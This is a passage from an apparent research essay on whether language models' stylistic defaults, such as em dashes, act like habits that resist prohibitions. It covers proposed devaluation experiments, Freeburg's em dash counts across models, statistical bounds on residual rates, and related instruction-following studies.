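Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a formula of this kind predicts how examples in a prompt change a model's behavior. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers from someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one, and then asked it yes-or-no questions. Each added example shifted the log-odds a little less than the one before, and the formula's predictions for data it had not been fitted to correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answers.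 If the formula is right, a strong default takes more evidence to overturn but does not weaken the effect of that evidence. The experiments did not involve instructions about style, so the formula is only a reasonable starting point here.

In a test based on the word game Taboo, an instruction largely overrode a model's strong default. Players of the game describe a word without using certain other words that would make the description easy. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in only 34% of its descriptions when it had not been told about them, and in 91% when it had. The odds of a violation fell roughly twentyfold, from about 1.9 to 0.1.

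Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured the influence of a word's usual meaning more precisely with a version of the Stroop task. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer under the new definition is "forest", but the usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" and keeps the same two possible answers. On average, all 11 models tested favored the right answer less strongly when the redefined word was one like "doctor" than when it was one like "class". Often this difference would not have caused a visible error. In the "doctor" example, Gemma 2 2B still favored "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to one.

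A stronger association with the usual answer generally meant slightly more interference. Each additional unit of preference for "hospital", in log-odds, lowered the preference for the right answer by only about 0.11 units. The reduction would have been close to a full unit if the definition had shifted every word by the same amount, so the definition evidently had more effect on words with stronger usual associations. For redefinitions that reversed a word's meaning, such as "small" for "big", the strength of the association made no clear difference. Some interference is therefore normal for any familiar response. To count as a habit, a style would have to be harder to override with instructions than other styles that are equally likely by default.

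Language models produce familiar text more accurately even when no instruction conflicts with it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, decoded simple ciphers with 92% accuracy when the answer was likely text and 47% when it was unlikely.

An experimenter can't infer steerability from the default alone. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found no clear relation between how strongly a model favored one side of a moral choice and how much more easily context moved it one way than the other. In some cases context moved a model away from a strong preference more easily than further towards it. Extreme defaults also make steerability harder to measure. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some models sit so close to one end of a scale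 that a prompt can hardly push them further. If a style appears in all 100 essays in a sample, its default odds could be 50 to one or 5,000 to one. To tell how much an instruction changed those odds, the experimenter needs far more essays or the model's token probabilities.

### Schulz and Scheuber's proposed experiment

The most detailed plan for a devaluation test on a machine comes from psychiatry. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, ask when a machine's behavior can count as evidence about a process in people. One of their examples is compulsivity, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more often than healthy volunteers for outcomes they knew had become worthless. The patients also knew less about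 which response had earned which outcome.

This has two main explanations. The patients may have excess habit, where the link from a cue to a response is too strong. Or they may have weak goal-directed control, where their record of what each response achieves is too poor to guide their choices. Either would make a person press for something worthless, so the devaluation test alone cannot distinguish them.

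In Schulz and Scheuber's experiment, two identical copies of an agent learn to respond to cues for rewards, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agents that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them. Next, the experimenter presents the cues again without feedback. Three further observations should show why an agent keeps responding.

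| Observation | Excess habit predicts | Weak goal-directed control predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and extended training | The agent ignores devaluation only after extended training | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after both |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | The agent responds to devaluation again | The agent still ignores devaluation |

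In a test of style, the cue might be a request for a recipe, and the model might earn red points for responding with a bulleted list. It might earn blue points for answering requests for travel advice in a plain paragraph. After the experimenter announces that red points are worthless, a goal-directed model should stop favoring lists for recipes but continue to use paragraphs for travel advice. A model with weak goal-directed control would be poor at using instructions of any kind, so it would fail after little training as well as after a lot. A strong default is harder to classify, because longer training can make a style more likely and so increase how often it appears despite an instruction against it. The experimenter would still need to compare changes in the odds of the style appearing.

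Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria for a result of this kind. The cause criterion requires a comparison with an identical copy that did not go through the same training, and a record of whether the difference persists in a new conversation. The alternatives criterion requires the experimenter to rule out explanations that involve no human-like process, such as general damage from training. For example, a heavily trained model that ignores a ban on em dashes might have become worse at following every instruction. The correspondence criterion requires results that match one theory's predictions and not those of its rivals.

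For a language model, the alternative explanation that most worries Schulz and Scheuber is that the model has read how people behave and is reproducing the pattern. They check for this with a told copy, a copy of the model that has not had the training but reads the training examples, or a description of the training, in its prompt. If the told copy also ignores devaluation, the experimenter cannot distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If the told copy responds normally, the training has produced something that reading about it did not. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter has to show that the told copy can use such a description in some other task, because a small model may be unable to use any description. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber consider the evidence limited, because the same text may have different effects in a prompt and in training.

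They say the experiment "has not been run", and no published study appears to have run it since. They also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None met all three criteria, and no study of a text-trained model included a told copy.

The closest experiment to a habit test on a language model concerns learned helplessness, the failure of animals to escape shocks after a period in which nothing they did made any difference. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game with two buttons. One copy in each pair earned rewards that depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then cleared the prompt, kept only the weights, and taught both copies a new task. The copy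 that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. A second experiment, in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers, had a similar result. This shows that researchers can train matched copies of a language model through rewards and detect a lasting difference in the weights. But no reward lost its value, so the experiment did not test for habit. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related study of whether human feedback makes a model's behavior resistant to later training, and how this depends on the amount of earlier experience.

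### Objections to the analogy

Instructing a model differs from devaluing a reward. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to work out for themselves that pressing the lever was no longer worthwhile. "Do not use em dashes" names the action directly, so a model can obey without representing what em dashes achieve. Experiments with people also rely on telling them which outcomes have become worthless, which answers this objection for the points in Schulz and Scheuber's design. But an ordinary ban on a style is closer to telling a person not to press the left key.

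A better imitation of the rat experiment would use an instruction that doesn't mention the action. The experimenter could tell the model that its answer will go to a program that crashes on em dashes, and see whether the dashes disappear. If they do, the model has combined two facts much as the rats did. If they don't, the experimenter should also try a direct ban, because the model may have missed the implication. Changing the reward without telling the model would be closer still to the rat experiment, but harder. The model would have to learn that the outcome is worthless without practicing the response, or the extra training would itself remove the response.

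A model can change its behavior in response to what it reads, as the Taboo players did. This answers another objection, that a model can't learn that a style has become unwanted because its weights stay fixed during a conversation. Fixed weights even help in a test, because they serve the same purpose as withholding food from the rats. They also mean that practice during a long chat can't strengthen a habit in the weights, so if em dashes become more frequent, the cause is the accumulating text.

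A harder objection to answer is that a language model may have no separate habit system to find. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent built from two neural networks. One network chose the actions but was penalized for departing from the other, simpler network, similar to the penalty for drift in preference tuning. In a navigation task, the simpler network learned to ignore the current goal. When the researchers disabled the network that chose the actions, the agent always headed for the place it had visited most often in training. A habit can thus be a simplified default, and on this theory the difference between a habit and a default is partly a matter of definition.

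But Moskovitz and colleagues designed their agent with two pathways, and nobody designs language models that way. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have components that an experimenter could silence separately. Without the silencing test, a researcher can still show that a style behaves like a habit, but this is a weaker claim because the networks that made slips in the Stroop and coffee tasks did so without a habit system.

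Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about habits, including the finding that habits become hard to break with long practice, so a model may simply reproduce the behavior this text describes. Schulz and Scheuber show how serious this problem can be with an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of trauma and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes when asked how a person would score. Schulz and Scheuber expect that the behavioral results of a devaluation experiment may also be predictable from text about habits, so they place most weight on the silencing test.

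Counting em dashes is less vulnerable to role-playing than a questionnaire, since the prompt need not mention habits or training. But newer models' training data probably includes many complaints that chatbots overuse em dashes, so these models might use them as part of playing a chatbot. Schulz and Scheuber test for this kind of role-playing by telling an untrained copy of the model to play the character. If a copy playing a typical chatbot used em dashes despite the ban as often as the trained model did, there would be no reason to attribute the result to practice.

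## Measuring how much of a style survives an instruction to drop it

Every test for habit in a model needs to measure how often a style still appears after the model is told not to use it, which the forum complaints don't report. This takes little more than a list of essay topics and a program that counts characters. The result needs careful interpretation, because a rate of zero may mean that the instruction worked, or only that the model hardly used the style in the first place.

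### The procedure

The experimenter first picks a feature that a program can count without judgment. The em dash works well because it has its own character code, but a model that stops using it may switch to something similar. Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* counted several kinds of dash in the output of a range of models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 en dashes, the shorter kind, and no em dashes, so a count of em dashes alone would have missed them. The Taboo experiment in *Don't Say It!* had a similar problem with words. Telling the model which words to avoid cut the share of descriptions containing one of them from 52.1% to 2.6%, but the share containing only another form of a forbidden word, such as its plural, fell less steeply, from 12.3% to 4.6%. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance which substitutes count.

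Each topic then needs three prompts. A neutral prompt asks for an essay and leaves the style open. An indirect prompt asks for something that tends to discourage the feature, such as plain prose without formatting. A direct prohibition names the feature. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) has useful wordings for prohibitions, such as "Do not use any semicolons in your response." Each is a single sentence added to an otherwise unchanged prompt, so no other difference in the prompt could have caused a change in the output.

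The topics, requested length and sampling settings should stay the same across all three prompts, though this can be difficult. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared models from six developers and had to use each developer's default settings because several don't let outsiders adjust the randomness. Some answers also broke off midway because hidden reasoning used up part of the length limit, so Jalal-Kamali had to raise it to let every model finish.

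Finally, the program counts the feature and divides by the number of words. The results to report are the rate per 1,000 words under the neutral prompt (the baseline), the rate under the direct prohibition (the residual rate), and the residual rate divided by the baseline, which is the share of the style that survives. The residual rate alone would mislead because it also depends on how strong the default was.

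### Freeburg's essays

Freeburg followed much of this procedure in February and March 2026. In the first of three studies, twelve models from five developers each wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics under a neutral prompt. They wrote ten more under an indirect prompt that asked for flowing prose without markdown, headings, bullets, bold type or lists. (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three of each, because Google limited how often Freeburg could use it.)

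Nine of the models stopped using markdown, Claude Haiku 3.5 nearly did, and the other two had used none even under the neutral prompt. The effect on em dashes varied much more. GPT-4.1 fell from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 from 6.95 to 5.41, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 to 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.53 to zero. Two of Meta's Llama models used no em dashes under either prompt.

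Freeburg interprets the remaining dashes as markdown leaking into prose. On this theory, models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and the em dash survives an instruction against formatting because it is also ordinary punctuation. That fits GPT-4.1 better than Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped em dashes without being told to. Freeburg's abstract gives GPT-4.1's rate as 9.1 "under suppression", but the prompt never mentioned em dashes, so the model didn't violate an instruction by using them.

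The second study added a direct ban on em dashes. Four models wrote under three conditions: a neutral prompt, a ban on markdown, and the same ban followed by "Do not use em dashes."

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, neutral prompt | Markdown forbidden | Em dashes forbidden too | Share surviving the direct prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
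| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 thus kept about a third of its em dashes when told to use none. Converting this into a change in odds requires an assumption about how many places in a text could hold a dash. If a text has 50 such places per 1,000 words, the instruction reduced the odds of a dash at each place by a factor of about 3.6 for GPT-4.1 and 6.5 for DeepSeek V3. If it has more, the factors approach the ratios of the dash rates without and with the instruction, which are 3.0 and 5.5.

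GPT-4.1 followed the ban on markdown much better than the ban on em dashes. In the first study it produced 6.27 markdown features per 1,000 words by default and none when the prompt ruled them out by name. A stylistic habit would produce this kind of difference, which is the best evidence of a habit in Freeburg's data. But there are other possible explanations. Users often ask for text without markdown, so GPT-4.1 may have had more training in obeying that request. An essay has only a few natural places for a heading or a list, but dozens for a dash. And the ban on em dashes came at the end of a list of other bans, so nobody knows how well it would have worked alone.

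GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding em dashes in longer essays. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on each of three topics, the direct prohibition cut the model's rate by about half, from 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words to 6.97. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 12.91 to zero. Freeburg explains GPT-4.1's result by saying that longer texts need more transitions and so have more places for a dash. But a rate per 1,000 words already accounts for length, so this explanation works only if longer essays also have more transitions per 1,000 words. The model may instead have followed the instruction less closely as the essay went on, or copied its own earlier dashes. Counting dashes in each successive 1,000 words would show whether the rate rises within an essay.

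For comparison, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by people, totaling 57,232 words. The essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 slightly exceeded that average even when told to use no em dashes. But essays use em dashes heavily as a genre. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language web pages and found only 0.58 per 1,000 words in January 2023, rising to 1.12 by January 2026 as AI-written text spread. A human rate can help to decide whether a model's default is excessive, but not whether the model obeyed a ban, since the target is then zero.

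The third study compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model wrote none in 9,241. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because if tuning had made no difference, all four would still have appeared in the base model's text about one time in 20. The first study makes chance a less likely explanation, since the two tuned Llama models wrote no em dashes there in about 40,000 words. Tuning evidently removed the model's slight tendency to use them. But this result cannot show how tuning might have strengthened the tendency in GPT-4.1, whose base version OpenAI has not released.

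### How much ten essays can show

The two studies that used the same neutral prompt got different baselines, which gives some idea of the noise. DeepSeek V3's baseline was 6.95 in one study and 8.66 in the other, and GPT-5.4's was 1.43 and 0.75. Differences of this size are unsurprising when a model writes only ten essays. GPT-5.4's two baselines correspond to about 14 and 8 dashes.

The surviving shares are uncertain for the same reason. If each condition in the second study also produced 10,000 words, GPT-4.1 wrote about 115 dashes under the neutral prompt and 39 under the prohibition. If the dashes are treated as independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the surviving share is 23% to 48% for GPT-4.1 and 11% to 31% for DeepSeek V3. Half the dashes survived in GPT-4.1's long essays, which is just above its interval, but with only three topics, one unusual essay could account for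 the difference.

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model produces em dashes independently at a rate of λ per 1,000 words, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 words is

P(no dashes) = e^(−10λ).

The probability of seeing no dashes in the sample falls to 5% when λ, the average number of dashes per 1,000 words, is about 0.3. A model with a higher rate would have produced at least one dash more than 95% of the time, so 0.3 is a reasonable upper bound. A user would notice even that rate, since about 26% of 1,000-word essays would contain at least one dash.

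The bound's implications for the instruction depend on the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 8.46, so at most about 3.5% of its em dashes survived, and the instruction clearly worked. GPT-5.4 started at only 0.75, so up to 40% could have survived, a larger share than in GPT-4.1. Its zero is good for users, but it is little evidence that GPT-5.4 follows the instruction better than GPT-4.1 did.

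Dashes also tend to cluster, since a model that has used one in an essay may be more likely to use another. If so, the effective sample is ten essays. Zero violations in ten essays is compatible with violations in as many as 26% of all essays. If each of those contained four dashes, the overall rate would be about one per 1,000 words, more than three times the earlier bound. The remedy is to test more topics, because longer essays would add words but not much independent evidence. It would also help to check whether models substitute other punctuation. Freeburg confirmed that the Llama models were not using en dashes or double hyphens instead, but reports no such check on the models that reached zero under the direct prohibition.

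These figures also cannot explain why models differ. Freeburg attributes the variation to RLHF but acknowledges using the term as shorthand for everything developers do after pretraining, which they mostly keep secret. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides their em dash use, and measuring the finished models cannot show which of those differences accounts for the gap in em dashes.

### Styles other than the em dash

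A model that ignores a ban on em dashes may obey a ban on something else, so testing a single feature is a poor way to judge how a model handles style instructions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) tests a figure of speech that many readers associate with AI, in which the writer denies one thing to assert another, as in "It isn't a tool. It's a partner." Three sizes of Claude model wrote 72 short Italian texts, half with a neutral prompt and half with an added line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the figure.

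| Genre | Uses per 10,000 words, neutral prompt | With the instruction | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 28% |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 | 17.2 | 30% |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 52% |

The models differed widely. Sonnet and Opus, the two larger ones, stopped using the figure altogether, while Haiku, the smallest, used it about half as often as before. The partial compliance in the averages therefore comes from Haiku alone and isn't typical of Claude models in general. With 12 texts per genre under each prompt, the drop in promotional text could be due to chance (p = 0.43).

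This figure of speech is much harder to count than a dash. *Artificial Epanorthosis* checked its Italian detector against passages that two people had labeled by hand, and only 45% of the passages the detector flagged contained the figure. The share was 82% for text written by models but only 17% for text written by people, so comparisons of the two understate how much more often models use it. The right target rate is also less obvious than for a punctuation mark, because people sometimes need to correct a misunderstanding. The paper aims for the human rate, about 12 to 14 uses per 10,000 words, which the instruction roughly achieved in oratory and argument.

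Models can also fail to adopt a format when told to. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scored models out of 1 on how well they complied with 21 kinds of instruction. When told to structure the body of a text as lists with dashes, Llama 3 models scored 0.97 to 0.99, Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07. Yet every model scored close to 1 when told to use positive language or to avoid contradictions. Someone who tested only the dashes might have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek-R1 could not follow style instructions at all.

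Jalal-Kamali's results are more encouraging. The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 20 prompts about style, each written with and without a request for a particular format. Every model used the format on at least 18 of the 20 prompts with the request and at most five of the 20 without it. However, these prompts served only to check that the test worked, and there were so few that a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from 3% to 30%. They also measured whether a model can adopt a style on request, which may be easier than dropping one it already favors.

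### Instructions about presentation in agent tasks

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. About half of the tasks included extra instructions on how to do them. In one example, an agent has to reply to an email about dinner from the user's husband, text him to check his inbox, and sign both messages "Love, Clara". If it leaves out the signature, it fails even if it arranges the dinner correctly.

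Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task three times in each of five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at tasks with extra instructions, the model met every other requirement and broke only an instruction. Instructions about what to say and how to present it were among the three kinds that models broke most often. The three GPT models were among the four most compliant, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate for all nine kinds of instruction.

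The 30.6% is the share of failures, not of all attempts, in which agents broke instructions. It also overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the task writers started with tasks that a reference model could complete, then added instructions intended to make it fail. The scoring seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on every instruction check they audited.

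The other two kinds of instruction that models violated most covered when to ask the user for clarification and which procedures to follow, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. Neither concerns style, which gives some support to the view that style failures are ordinary lapses in following instructions. The evidence is not conclusive, because Yang and colleagues chose instructions that would require agents to depart from their default behavior in general. They also did not run the same tasks without the instructions, so there is no baseline for measuring how much an instruction changed the agents' behavior.

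When they repeated runs with the same model, task and harness, one run succeeded and the other failed in 21.7% of comparisons. Anyone who sees a model break an instruction should therefore run the prompt several more times before concluding that the model cannot follow it.

### The newest models

Em dashes have become much less of a problem. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words in Graphite's articles, compared with 2.92 for its predecessor, Opus 5. In the same collection, Druck found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88% below that of articles people wrote before ChatGPT. Users of either model who object only to em dashes may never need to forbid them.

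Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also uses far fewer em dashes than the previous version. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) that the testing company Artificial Analysis put 900 questions to the model without a system prompt. The model used about one em dash in every 20 replies, down from an average of 6.4 per reply. Its replies were also 43% shorter, which alone would have cut the average to about 3.6, but the rate per word still fell by almost 99%. In the same test, the new version had only an estimated 25% chance of beating the old one on how natural it sounded.

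All of these are baselines, so the residual rates of zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are still the best direct evidence that models have become better at obeying a ban on em dashes. Of the two, only the Claude Opus 4.6 result is strong evidence. No published study appears to have measured how much of any style survives a direct prohibition in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

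Repeating Freeburg's test on these models would achieve little. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even with no instruction to avoid them, a set of ten essays would contain none about 86% of the time. An experimenter would need about two million words written under the neutral prompt to observe 30 em dashes.

A better test would forbid something that each model still overuses. When Druck and two colleagues added Opus 5.5 to the comparison, they found that it wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people did and "rather than simply" 32 times as often. GPT-6 Astra's rate of describing what things are not was about 12 times that of human writers. Druck told Franzen that asking a model to avoid "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement, had worked well in his own writing experiments, but he gave no rates. Graphite has released its articles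 and its list of overused phrases, so researchers have the baselines and could run the test by adding one sentence to the prompt and counting again.

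## Ruling out other reasons why the instruction failed

In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4.1 still used about a third as many em dashes when the prompt banned them. A habit could explain this, but so could more ordinary causes. The instruction may have been unclear, or the model may have been unable to follow it. The instruction's effect may have weakened over a long text, or another instruction may have conflicted with it. Mentioning em dashes in the ban may even have caused some of them. An experimenter can check most of these explanations with a few extra runs of the same prompt.

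### Unclear instructions

Users sometimes complain that a model broke an instruction they never actually gave. Freeburg's first prompt, for example, ruled out markdown but didn't mention em dashes. Even "do not use em dashes" leaves open whether a quotation may keep its dashes and whether the rule also covers the next essay. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) distinguishes one-off requests from standing rules. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is complete once the model finds one, while a request to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search applies until the user changes it. Someone who writes "take out the em dashes" has asked for an edit to one draft, so dashes in the next draft don't clearly break a rule.

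Stating the rule in several ways helps test whether the wording caused the failure, because wording can make a large difference. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) used three wordings to ask Qwen3.5 9B, a mid-sized model, to label financial news with the opposite of its true sentiment. The model still gave the true label 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the wordings. A spread that wide is possible only if one wording nearly always worked and another usually failed.

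Wording affects newer and larger models less, but it still affects them. *Instruction Capacity* describes a test that gives a model credit only if it succeeds on every one of several close variants of a task. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than with the usual method, and 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most robust model tested. If a model uses em dashes under one wording of the ban but not under four others, the wording is the most likely cause, because a habit should persist under any clear statement of the rule.

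### The recognition test

A model may break a rule because it can't identify what the rule covers. The recognition test checks this by showing the model a text and asking whether the text obeys the rule. For em dashes, an experimenter could take 20 short passages from the model's own essays, leave the em dashes in ten of them, and replace them with commas, hyphens or en dashes in the other ten. The experimenter would then give the model each passage in a new conversation, with the rule and a yes-or-no question. A model that always answered "yes" would get only ten right, and one that guessed at random would get 18 or more right in about one of every 5,000 runs of the test.

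A model that scores close to ten does not know the rule well enough to follow it. It may be mistaking hyphens for em dashes, for instance, in which case a definition may be all it needs. A model that scores 18 or more knows the rule and does not follow it, as one would expect of a habit. But one would expect the same of a strong default or a momentary lapse, so a pass leaves all three possible. (Training can also damage recognition, so an experimenter who compares copies of a model with different amounts of training has to test each copy.)

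No published study appears to have given this test to a model that kept using em dashes. The closest is Zhu and Yuan's experiment on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each conversation began with one standing rule that later messages did not repeat. After 3 to 12 turns, Zhu and Yuan asked the model a question to which the rule applied. Whenever the answer didn't follow the rule, they asked the model to restate the rule instead, in a copy of the same conversation so that the reminder could not influence the answer.

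Of 875 answers, 79 failed, and in 70 of them (89%) the model could restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the models could also restate the rule in 27 of the other 32. These figures probably overstate how often models knew a rule and broke it, because Zhu and Yuan also counted an answer as a failure if it followed the rule but did not do what the user had just asked. Restating a rule is also easier than applying it to a text.

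A model that can apply a rule to a finished text may still be unable to follow it while writing. When Zhu and Yuan extended some conversations to 50 turns, six models restated a numerical rule correctly in all 24 cases but broke it in five. All five failures involved counting something within the answer. This kind of counting is hard for models, so a trained response need not have caused the failures.

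Avoiding em dashes takes no counting, but it is still worth checking that the model can do it. The simplest way is to give the model one of its own finished essays and ask it to replace every em dash. If it succeeds, something other than inability caused the original failure. A forum user tried something similar with ChatGPT, which failed, but that was one attempt at one sentence.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

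An early attempt to separate knowing what to do from doing it dealt with problem solving rather than style. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered math problems and puzzles. One makes the rabbits in Fibonacci's breeding puzzle permanently infertile, so their number never grows. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

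For the math problems, Jang and colleagues had a model write 450 altered versions of 90 problems from the AIME, an American competition. They kept only the 34 that were solvable, free of contradictions and different in their solution from the original. This screening makes ambiguity an unlikely explanation for the errors. Another model then read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judged whether the solver had registered the altered condition. The main score leaves out every attempt that had not:

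score = correct answers among attempts that registered the condition / all attempts that registered it.

On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B registered the changed condition in 81.8% of attempts, compared with 75.6% for its conventional counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But when it had registered the condition, QwQ-32B solved only 49.2% of the problems, compared with 59.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. QwQ-32B seems to have registered the change more often but then fallen back on the familiar solution.

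This comparison is weaker than it looks because, with only 34 problems, the margins of error overlap. The two scores also cover different attempts, and QwQ-32B's may include harder conditions that the other model never registered. Across all attempts, the gap shrinks to about three points (42.5% against 45.8%).

A comparison within one model is more convincing. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without long working, using the same weights. On the puzzles, it identified the altered condition in 96% of attempts with long working and 84% without. Of those attempts, it solved 38% with long working and 74% without, and the gap was almost as wide across all attempts. The model usually identified the change and could evidently solve many of these puzzles, so the drop isn't explained by missing the change or lacking the ability to solve them. However, long working made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5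 Flash on the same puzzles.

Because a model might take an odd condition for a misprint, Jang and colleagues added hints that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the hint, so suspicion of a misprint was at most part of the cause.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested models from 0.8 to 27 billion weights in the Qwen3.5 family on instructions that reverse a familiar task. The model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly under the normal instruction:

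failure rate = P(usual answer under the altered instruction | correct answer under the normal one).

| Model size (billions of weights) | Reading questions: correct under the normal instruction | Reading questions: failure rate | Sentiment of short comments: failure rate | Arithmetic (MultiArith): failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 98.0% | 89.8% | 21.5% |
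| 4 | 90.6% | 80.7% | 29.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 92.8% | 25.1% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 95.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 17.7% |

A model that picked options at random would have a failure rate of 25% on the reading questions. The two smallest models gave the usual answer almost every time, so they were not guessing. The arithmetic figures are less reliable, especially for the smallest model, which solved only about 16 of the 180 problems under the normal instruction.

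The small models gave the usual answer, as they would if a habit had overridden the altered instruction, but the study doesn't show that they understood that instruction. Answering a question correctly is good evidence that a model can do the normal task, but not that it knows what "answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly" means. Establishing that would take something like the recognition test. The models also had to answer immediately, with their reasoning mode switched off. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure shows when models fail, not why.

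Models seem to get better at using unusual instructions as they grow, which would explain the trend with size. The largest model gave up the right answer most readily on two of the three tasks. There is no sign that its tendency to give the right answer was weaker, since it was also the most accurate model under the normal instruction.

A model's error rate when nothing conflicts also matters. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described penalty shootouts under altered rules and asked models who had won. When teams scored by missing the net, Gemma 2 27B named the right winner only 48% of the time. Its accuracy was only 81% under the normal rules, so some of its errors had nothing to do with the change. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that models may have erred by chance, since wrong answers tended to come with lower confidence. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and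 Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, scored 100% under every set of rules when the prompt contained no worked examples.

### Long texts and crowded prompts

Models follow rules less reliably as a conversation or answer gets longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested rules over conversations of 50 turns, and accuracy on even a single rule fell by up to 12%. *Instruction Capacity* reports a decline of more than 38% when several rules apply at once. In one task from *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models had to write 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a special requirement, and no model produced more than 40 that did.

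Mittal found that models mostly keep following a ban when given a second task, but not every model does so in long conversations. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, although it always included a required reference number. Gemma 4 31B followed the ban throughout.

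To find out whether the length of the conversation or the text caused a failure, an experimenter can ask for a short text in a new conversation and put the rule at the end of the prompt. According to *Instruction Capacity*, repeating the instruction there brought compliance back to 90 to 100% in many of Mittal's tests. This doesn't prove that the model had lost track of the instruction, because repeating an instruction may also strengthen it. But if em dashes still appear in a short answer right after the rule, length didn't cause the failure. GPT-4.1 wrote its 1,000-word essays right after the ban, so length can explain little of the em dash use that remained in them.

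Crowding is another possibility. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the decline in compliance as the number of rules grows as a result that several studies have replicated. Much of it is simple arithmetic. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, the chance that it follows all n of them is

P(all rules followed) = p^n.

If a model follows each rule with probability p = 0.95, independently of the others, it follows all of ten rules about 60% of the time and all of 80 rules less than 2% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* reports that with 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one. This is about what the formula predicts for models that are still fairly reliable on each rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on individual instructions fell much less than the chance of following them all.

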